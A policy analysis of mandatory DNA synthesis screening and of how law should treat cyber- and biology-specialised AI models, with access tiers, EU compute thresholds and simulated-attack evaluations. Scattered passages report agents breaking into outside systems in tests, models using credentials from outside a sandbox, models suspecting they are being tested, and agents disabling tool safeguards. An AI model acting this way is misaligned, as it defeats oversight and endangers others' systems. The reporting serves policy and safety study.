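A customer uploads a sequence to a DNA synthesis company, which builds the DNA chemically and mails it. Many companies also make RNA to order. Synthesis screening means checking who is buying and what they have ordered before making it.

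The company checks the customer by confirming the person's identity and looking for a legitimate reason to want the material, such as a post at a university laboratory. It usually checks the order with software that compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match is called a "sequence of concern", meaning DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

Vaccine researchers routinely order pieces of viruses, so a match doesn't show that the customer intends harm. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that after a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A university group with a record of influenza research will probably get an influenza gene after answering a few questions. The supplier should refuse and report an order for the same gene from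 a stranger who can't explain why they want it.

Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, wants Congress to make screening compulsory because companies that screen can lose customers to competitors that don't. Many DNA synthesis companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and follow its common screening protocol, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away.

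### Why people who disagree about AI support screening

On 3 June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials published a call for mandatory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise it. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make DNA.

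People with very different views of AI can support screening because the supplier runs the same checks whether a sequence came from a specialised protein model, a chatbot or a biologist who has never used either. Someone who thinks AI adds little to the danger can still want suppliers to know their customers. Legislators also don't have to decide whether ESM3 is general-purpose or choose a compute threshold that will soon be out of date.

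DNA suppliers are also easier to supervise than biological AI tools. The Global Risk Index found more than a thousand such tools. Far fewer companies make DNA to order, and they have premises, revenue and customers to lose. A regulator can test a supplier by placing a mock order for a dangerous sequence and checking whether the supplier flags it, which is much safer than testing a model by asking it to design a new virus. Screening still works after a developer has published a model's weights, because a person running a private copy still needs DNA.

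The AI executives gave up little by signing. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) pointed out that July, the letter's duties would fall on DNA companies, not AI developers. But some of the DNA companies signed too, so the letter is more than an attempt by one industry to shift the burden to another.

The DNA companies stand to gain from a law that forces cheaper rivals to screen. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture, where established firms shape rules to suit themselves, among the policy's challenges. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would help prevent this, and that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. It also cites a British analysis that put the security benefit of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent.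 The claim about low cost is firmer than that figure, which depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

### The United States

The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance to suppliers of synthetic DNA in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also set the reporting threshold for biological models, made screening a condition of research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the details in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

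Under the framework, anyone with federal funding for life-sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, says the condition also covered benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Manufacturers of these machines had until 13 October 2026 to build in sequence screening, according to a compliance guide from the Center for Health Security. Suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance.

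On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in early August without a new version. On 16 July 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that it could not determine whether OSTP had revised or replaced the framework.

In the meantime, it was unclear what suppliers had to do. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats the 2025 order as having cancelled the funding requirements. ARI thought suppliers to federally funded researchers still had to screen. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected a stricter stage to begin on 13 October, when suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. When he wrote this, eleven days before that date, the guidance that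 was supposed to explain how had not appeared.

The White House issued a replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

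NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and screening systems. This should be considerably better than letting suppliers vouch for themselves. But NIST is a measurement and standards body with little experience of policing companies, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

The penalties fall mainly on researchers. Someone who buys from an uncertified supplier can lose federal funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to block purchases from uncertified suppliers. A supplier that breaks the rules risks losing its certification and therefore its federally funded customers.

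A supplier with no federally funded customers risks nothing by ignoring the policy. Private individuals and start-ups using investors' money can buy from any supplier. A future president could also withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's order.

Congress could remove both weaknesses. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate DNA suppliers. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, the bill includes mandatory checks on orders and customers, audits, and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. Senator Cotton's office lists several DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, among the bill's supporters.

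The House of Representatives has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI is already asking for a combined version early in the next Congress that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever their customers are. California has considered its own bill, AB 1864, but Gammack worries that different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

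### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. The Commission's accompanying staff paper, *European Biotech Act* (2026), presents the proposal mainly as a way to help biotechnology companies raise money and bring products to market sooner. Biosecurity is a smaller part of the package, although the European Parliament had asked for screening standards in July 2025.

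The Act would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers and to report suspicious transactions. It would also cover benchtop synthesisers. Unlike the American policy, it would apply to sales in general, so a privately funded company would face the same checks as a university. National authorities would enforce the rules, and each member state would set its own penalties, so fines for the same failure might vary between countries.

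The proposal also provides for an advisory group to monitor AI models in biology. This is a modest response to the gap in the AI Act, which probably doesn't cover ESM3. The group could warn the Commission about a worrying model, but its advice wouldn't oblige a developer to test the model or restrict access to it. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Biotech Act also place duties on developers.

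None of this is law yet. On 1 June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, was still sending its delegations the Commission's supporting analysis. Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before suppliers have any duties under it, and either could change the biosecurity provisions.

In its screening guidance of October 2024, Britain advised DNA suppliers to check customers and sequences, and advised customers to buy from suppliers that do. The guidance is voluntary, so a supplier that ignores it faces no penalty. Under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, anyone who develops a biological weapon can be imprisoned for life, but the Act doesn't require DNA companies to find out what their customers are doing. British chemical weapons law has the same weakness, because it doesn't require makers of drug-design software to check how their customers use it.

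To make the guidance compulsory, Britain would have to choose a regulator, give it powers to inspect suppliers and set a penalty. None of the regulators in the earlier cases is an obvious choice. The MHRA has expertise in biology but regulates medicines and medical devices, and much synthetic DNA never becomes part of either. Public research funders could act sooner by making the guidance a condition of their grants, but this would leave out private buyers, as the American policy does. Ministers could cite the estimate of £3.50 in benefits for every £1 as an economic argument for a law that covers everyone.

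### Buyers and machines outside the rules

A dishonest customer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened, and 90% of those did it well, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would face competent screening 72% of the time. But a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening by ordering from one of them.

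For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts somewhat with the American plan to certify suppliers, because honest researchers need to know which companies are certified, and dishonest buyers can use the same information to find those that aren't. A law that covers every supplier would remove most of this problem within one country.

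American screening rules wouldn't directly apply to suppliers abroad, but Hopkins argues that they could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will want access to the American market. This seems plausible for large exporters, since American universities are valuable customers, but less so for companies that sell only in their own country.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang 王方, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by *Science*, gives American specialists' reactions to the November policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it, but warned that someone could split an order across several suppliers so that none saw the whole design. S. 3741 would support ways for suppliers to detect such orders without revealing their customers' confidential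 work to each other.

With benchtop machines, there may be no outside company to check the sequence. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build in screening. The November policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy applies only to new machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. She also noted that scientists can alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch, which screening doesn't cover.

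### Designs that don't resemble known threats

Comparing an order with a database works best when the order resembles something in it. AI can propose sequences with no close relative in nature, as ESM3 did with its fluorescent protein. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past existing screening tools, and several developers then updated their tools.

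Updates will probably have to continue for as long as design tools improve. Screeners could instead judge a sequence by its likely function, as was planned for the October 2026 stage of the American standard. This is much harder than looking for a resemblance, because biologists often can't tell from a sequence alone what it will do. A strict system would also flag many harmless orders, each of which would take up staff time and delay research.

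Still, a design that screening does not flag may be harmless in practice. The Congressional Research Service stresses in its November update that scientists would have to make and test AI-generated designs to learn whether they work. An attacker with an unfamiliar design might need many attempts, as ESM3's developers did, and each order would give the supplier another chance to ask questions.

The customer check doesn't depend on recognising the sequence, but it offers less protection against a trusted scientist with a good employer and a plausible project, who would pass at most suppliers.

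### Whether screening can replace duties on model makers

The United States has so far relied on screening and largely has not regulated the models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the November policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, "not necessarily" on developers of biological design tools. A separate federal policy from July 2026 restricts dangerous research on pathogens but does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models, unless it involves entities of concern, such as certain foreign countries.

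This division makes sense for most biological models. A program that predicts whether two proteins will interact gives an attacker little help, and screening would still apply to anything its user wanted to make. Testing and registering every such program would burden thousands of scientists and add very little safety. Screening is also the better remedy for models that are already public, because a DNA supplier can still refuse to make what someone designs with a downloaded copy.

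Relying on screening alone is much harder to justify for the most capable tools, which may be the most dangerous and are the most likely to produce designs that a screening system won't recognise. Their developers could help by testing a model before release and privately telling NIST and the makers of screening software which kinds of design it handles well. Screening companies can't easily work this out themselves, especially if the model or its training data is secret. Managed access and controls on the most hazardous data would also mean that fewer people could produce designs that screening misses.

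Duties on developers also offer some protection where screening is missing. British suppliers can legally skip screening, and so can American suppliers with only private customers. If one of those suppliers fills a dangerous order, the developer's decision about who could use the model may have been the only earlier check. Screening should come first because it covers every source of designs and costs relatively little. Duties on developers should be added only for the riskiest models.

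Screening also fits Wang and colleagues' advice to regulate uses and consequences instead of technologies. But no American or British regulator was already responsible for supervising DNA suppliers. The United States had to work through research grants and give the task to a standards body, and Britain has given it to nobody. The approach is also specific to biology. Poisons need controls on precursors instead, and a program that finds flaws in computer code needs no supplier, because an attacker can use its output directly.

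## Specialised cyber and life-science models built on general-purpose ones

ESM3 and Evo 2 are narrow because their developers trained them almost entirely on biological data. But many of the strongest tools for cybersecurity, and some for biology, now start as general-purpose models. A company then tunes the model for one field, changes its safeguards or gives it specialised software to operate. Lawmakers who treat narrow and general systems differently need to decide which category these adapted models belong in.

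### Three ways to specialise a general-purpose model

In September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash for general use and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for finding and repairing flaws in software. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes the two as variants with a shared core. The cyber version has looser safeguards on cybersecurity work, so Google offers it only to trusted defenders. Google says it prioritised repairing flaws over exploiting them, but it doesn't say how much extra training the cyber version received.

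*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists those defenders as governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and telephone networks, and companies whose software many others rely on. More than 650 organisations take part. Each must give access only to its own security staff and use protections such as multi-factor authentication. Other Google Cloud customers can run the same repair software, CodeMender, with publicly available models.

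OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI itself classified the model's cyber risk as "Critical", one level above its predecessor's, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI first released the model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, an access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

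Anthropic instead offers one model under two sets of safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of the same model, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, but a classifier (a program that sorts requests) blocks requests for penetration testing and most kinds of biology research, and a different model answers them. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

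Mythos handles such requests for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of vetted access for security work, which also apply to some of Anthropic's other models. Anthropic tested one of those models, Claude Opus 5.5, under the safeguards for different tiers, giving it five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations.

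| Access | Who qualifies | Permitted work | Trials completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | Anyone | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, finding flaws in one's own code | 0 |
| Defense | Teams protecting their own systems, smaller security firms, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also analysing malware, investigating incidents and confirming flaws | 4 |
| Red Team | Internal and government testing teams, security testing firms | Also authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | 34 |
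| Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test high-risk systems such as power grids | Work with the fewest blocks | Not reported |

Opus 5.5 completed either none of the trials or 68% of them, depending only on its safeguards. Anthropic expects to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days. Red Team reviews may take weeks, and individual researchers can't currently join that tier. Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government.

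Otherwise, developers largely make these access decisions themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. A security firm that a developer turns down may lose business to a competitor that the developer accepts, and it has no sector regulator to complain to.

A general-purpose model can also operate narrow biological tools as an agent. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source programs for designing proteins and predicting their shapes. Anthropic asked it to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Two outside organisations tested designs for 12 targets in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical.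 On three targets, Mythos's designs attached ten times more strongly than the best entries in public design competitions. For one of the three, though, Anthropic's comparison left out an entry that attached to a different part of the target about as strongly as Mythos's best design.

Mythos 5.1 also wrote more efficient code for seven narrow biological models, which made the two versions of Evo 2 run 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast without changing their output. Life scientists apply for access to Mythos through a programme that Anthropic developed with the US government, and in September only American organisations had access. The protein programs have no such conditions, and anyone can connect them to a different agent.

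### Whether a tuned model is still general-purpose

Wang and colleagues, who want lawmakers to regulate uses of AI, would count the models in all three arrangements as general-purpose. They argue that a general-purpose model remains one even after someone fine-tunes it for a single prediction task, because it still relies on the broad internal representation it learned in its original training. Someone can fine-tune a working model without knowing how its developer built it.

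The UK government's definition is less clear. It covers foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, but doesn't specify whether these are the tasks a model can do or the tasks its developer offers it for. Flash Cyber can presumably still write a letter, so it is general if everything it can do counts. If only the tasks it is offered for count, it is narrow, but a company could then change a model's legal category by rewriting its terms of service, a problem that Wang and colleagues' approach avoids.

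Cyber skill is also hard to separate from general skill. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that Anthropic said this ability came from general gains in coding and reasoning, without security-specific training. Google, conversely, credits cybersecurity training with part of the improvement in coding and reasoning across both versions of Gemini 3.8.

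Legislators would therefore struggle to regulate cyber models without also regulating coding models. Evo 2's developers could exclude viruses that infect people from its training data and still have a useful model of DNA, but a developer who excluded everything relevant to software flaws would probably get a model that was worse at programming.

### The EU rule for companies that modify a model

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's original developer differently from a company that modifies it later. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original developer tunes its own model, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle, never a new model. On that reading, Google remains the provider of Flash Cyber and keeps its duties under the AI Act, even if it markets the model for only one job. The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8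 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026) lists documentation, copyright and training data among the subjects those duties cover.

A different company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* identifies as the core of the test. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is the one already mentioned for ESM3, a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't, according to Freshfields.

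Suppose a security firm wants to tune an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The firm would become a provider if it used more than 2.1 × 10^24, a third of the original model's compute. If it could not estimate the original model's compute, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22, because that model is below the level at which the law presumes systemic risk.

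| Tokens used for tuning | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold if the original compute is known | Share of the threshold if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 2% | 126% |
| 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 120% | about 7,600% |

Training on 10 billion tokens, a large amount of specialised text, uses only a five-hundredth of the compute that would make the firm a provider. The substitute threshold is about 63 times lower than the real one, so training on 100 billion tokens would exceed the substitute but not the real threshold. The firm's status would then depend on what it knows about the original model, which gives it a good reason to learn more about that model.

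The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high and expects companies that modify a model to become providers only in exceptional cases. That is reasonable for the many businesses that tune a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Even a company over the threshold generally has duties only for its own modification. But compute is a weak sign of a change in dangerous capability, for the same reasons as in biology. The difference between Fable and Mythos involves no training compute, yet it changes what a customer can do more than most tuning would. Anthropic remains the provider of both, so the EU rule works there, but only because one company controls the model and its safeguards.

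### Cyber law and whom it binds

No sector regulator in Britain, the EU or the United States approves flaw-finding software before its release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives advice but has no regulatory powers. Computer-misuse law, product-security law and export controls affect such software, but mostly bind someone other than its developer.

Computer-misuse law applies to the person who breaks into a computer. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authority, and an attack that causes serious damage to human welfare or national security can carry a life sentence. The American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also centres on unauthorised access. Penetration testers stay within these laws by getting the owner's permission, which is why the developers' terms require it.

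The British Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool intending that someone use it for such a crime, or believing that someone is likely to. A developer that vets its customers and cuts off misuse would be hard to convict. But the Act doesn't require developers to vet anyone, and a prosecutor would have to prove the developer's state of mind.

Agents make intent harder to establish. The American companies' agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 apparently did so without anyone telling them to, so an offence that requires a person to intend to gain access doesn't fit these cases well. Developers can test for this behaviour, though computer-misuse law does not require them to. Anthropic put several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate the model). Most scenarios could not be solved within the sandbox.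 Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 binds the makers, importers and distributors of products that attackers might target. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems. A manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws and must provide security updates for a support period, usually at least five years. If someone is actively exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer has 24 hours to give the authorities an early warning. The reporting duties began in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027.

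The Act would require a company that sold a flaw-finding program to make the program itself secure, but it wouldn't limit what the program could do to other people's software. Even so, the Act may be the closest thing cybersecurity has to DNA synthesis screening, because it can reduce harm whatever tool an attacker uses. Even an attacker with a private copy of a model can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired. But repairs depend on thousands of manufacturers making them and millions of users installing them, whereas DNA screening depends on a few suppliers refusing orders. The workload is growing quickly. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first access programme for defenders, found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security.

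Export controls apply to anyone who sends controlled software or technical knowledge abroad. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries now coordinate controls on dual-use goods, added products specially designed to create, deliver or command "intrusion software". This is software designed to avoid detection or defeat protections and then extract data or take control. Security researchers complained that the wording would hinder ordinary work, and in 2017 the member states exempted the sharing of information to disclose flaws or respond to incidents. A general-purpose model, however capable, is not specially designed for intrusion, so it probably falls outside the entry. There is a stronger case for including a model tuned to develop exploits. Open weights would be exempt, as with drug-design software, because the controls do not cover what is already public.

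In June 2026 the US government went much further with Anthropic, ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even for those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone on 12 June. Officials acted after Amazon and other companies reportedly warned that people could get round the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary let Mythos 5 return to selected American organisations. LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that there were more than 100 of them. It also reports that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

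This order bound the developer directly and was based on specific capabilities of the models, regardless of their range of other capabilities. It also shows the harm of acting without a settled procedure, since every customer, including hospitals and banks defending their own networks, lost access to the affected models overnight. Other developers had no published criteria for predicting whether they would face a similar order.

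The EU AI Act places duties on developers in advance, but only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission's code of practice lists offensive cyber capability among the risks those developers must assess. A small, purpose-built program equally good at finding software flaws would fall outside those duties. In this field, narrow tools therefore face less regulation than general ones, the opposite of what the UK government expected.

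### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

Britain's AI Security Institute measures AI models' cyber capability on simulated networks. Its main test simulates a company's network and divides a complete attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of it. The model works alone with ordinary security software. The Institute has estimated that a human expert would need 14 to 20 hours to complete all the steps.

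In a study published in March 2026, the Institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best single attempt reached step 22. On a second simulation, a seven-step attack on industrial control equipment, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

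In April the Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the attack in two of ten attempts. In May the Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed the industrial simulation, which no earlier model had done.

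These networks were easier to attack than many real ones because no staff defended them and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute said it could not tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. But the tests do show that a general-purpose model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network.

### Comparisons with purpose-built systems

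A decade earlier, this kind of work needed purpose-built software. Mayhem found and repaired flaws without a language model and won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, but that contest used a simplified operating system that DARPA had made for it. The finalists in DARPA's next such contest, which ended in 2025, worked on real open-source software and combined general-purpose language models with older program-analysis tools.

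Current comparisons mostly compare general models with specialised versions of general models. SC Media reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a public test of finding flaws in C and C++ code, which was higher than Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of repairing flaws, it got 47.2% right at the first attempt, while a leading general model got 47.8% at a higher cost. Google also says its Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct repairs from Flash Cyber as from the best commercial models. A smaller specialised model therefore seems to match or slightly outperform larger general ones, and it is cheaper to run.

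Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. On one set of simulated operations, Anthropic reports scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but each company used different tasks, so the gap may mean little. A comparison between Anthropic's own models is more reliable. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. Opus 5.5, a general model that anyone can use with safeguards on, came close to the model that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

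The companies ran or selected most of these tests themselves, and none of the tests compares a general model with a purpose-built program that contains no language model. The results are enough to reject the idea that dangerous cyber capabilities are found mainly in narrow systems, but they don't show that a system must be general to have them.

### Agents and biological tools

In biology, narrow tools still have abilities that general-purpose models lack, so the concern is about combining the two. The Frontier Model Forum describes this concern in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief it published on 31 July 2026 after consulting experts from its member companies and the biosecurity field. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

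The Forum argues that the combination can create greater risks than either part alone. An agent could let people with little training use advanced tools, by choosing the right program, preparing the data and interpreting the results. It could also help experts do things that would otherwise be impractical, by linking several tools into one process and improving a design over many rounds.

The Forum is most concerned about agents paired with tools that help design, modify or improve biological material, plan experiments, or build further tools. It expects greater risk if the agent can also send work to an automated laboratory, or if its open weights let other people modify it. It largely sets aside tools that only classify samples or check the quality of data. This distinction is more useful than size or generality because it depends on what the tool contributes to a project. Mythos's protein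 work fits the description of a risky combination, although its purpose was medical.

The Forum ran no experiments for the brief and relies on other people's research. In a June 2026 assessment, RAND found that language-model agents can already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. Another RAND study, from July, suggests that safeguards built into individual tools won't be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. Both findings weaken the argument that novices can't use biological tools because they can't program. Consistent with this, Teran's spring survey found that AI substantially helped people with computational biology but did not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory work.

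Other evidence in the brief is weaker. For the claim that agents could make an attack easier to organise, the Forum cites a RAND experiment from January 2024 in which teams planned a hypothetical biological attack with or without a chatbot. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The chatbots were far less capable than current agents and could not operate tools, so the result neither supports nor refutes the Forum's claim. Most of the brief's statements about harm use "may" or "could", which fits the evidence.

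The Forum suggests restricting access, logging activity and adding human review for higher-risk work. Developers would need to monitor the agent's calls to other programs, since a single conversation may look harmless. The Forum leaves open how to test an agent and a tool together, how much risk each increase in autonomy adds, and which combinations are dangerous enough to restrict. Its brief names no specific tools, sets no threshold, and doesn't say who should be legally responsible if one company's agent operates a university's protein model and a cloud laboratory carries out the work. Member companies have an interest in how that last question is answered. The brief concludes that no single entity can manage these risks, but it doesn't commit member companies to any action.

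### Rules based on capability or on generality

These cases support both sides of a dispute over which models should trigger legal duties. The EU AI Act mainly uses a model's generality to decide. Regulators could instead impose duties on any model with a specified dangerous capability, however narrow the model is. OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the American order of June 2026 both took roughly this approach, although the rating was voluntary and the order was improvised.

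Cybersecurity provides the best argument for basing regulation on generality. The most capable models come from a few companies that regulators can find. These models can gain cyber skills as a side effect of better coding, so duties based on generality apply before anyone knows the models have those skills. The argument extends to biology if AI agents become the usual way to operate narrow tools. Requiring the agents' developers to monitor for dangerous work could then cover hundreds of tools whose makers are too small or scattered to supervise.

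That protection fails if the agent has open weights, if the user is a biologist who can run the tools without help, or if a specialised program involves no general-purpose model. The security firm that tuned a model with 10 billion tokens would have duties under a capability-based rule if the tuned model could carry out serious attacks. It would have none under the EU's compute test, and the original developer might not know that the tuned version existed.

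Capability is harder to write into law. Opus 5.5 completed 0, 4 or 34 trials out of 50 depending on its safeguards. The Institute's models got further when they could use more tokens, and Mythos needed protein programs to design its binders. A law would have to state which safeguards, tools and token limit a tester should assume. Testing with safeguards off makes sense if the weights are public or might be stolen, while testing with safeguards on better measures what an ordinary customer can do.

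The tests may also be unreliable. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 produced output expressing suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A company that tests its own models also has a reason to interpret unclear results favourably, and different companies' scores are often not comparable. An independent tester with legal access to the models would deal with these last two problems, but the models' behaviour in real use would remain hard to predict.

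Wang and colleagues would prefer rules about uses to either approach. Computer-misuse law already bans nearly every hostile use of a cyber model, but prosecutors usually act after the damage, and many attackers live where they can't be reached. This seems close to the exception Wang and colleagues allow for severe harm that rules about use demonstrably can't prevent. Their objection to technical triggers also applies less to capability tests than to FLOP counts, since a capability test at least measures something an attacker would want.

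Cost is the main remaining argument against a pure capability rule. If every developer had to prove that its model lacked dangerous capabilities, a student who tuned a small model to correct spelling would need a cyber evaluation. To avoid this, regulators would have to use some simpler feature to decide which models to test. Generality and compute can serve this purpose for the largest models. For smaller ones, the task the model was tuned for is a better guide, and a developer who advertises a program that finds exploitable flaws has already disclosed that task.
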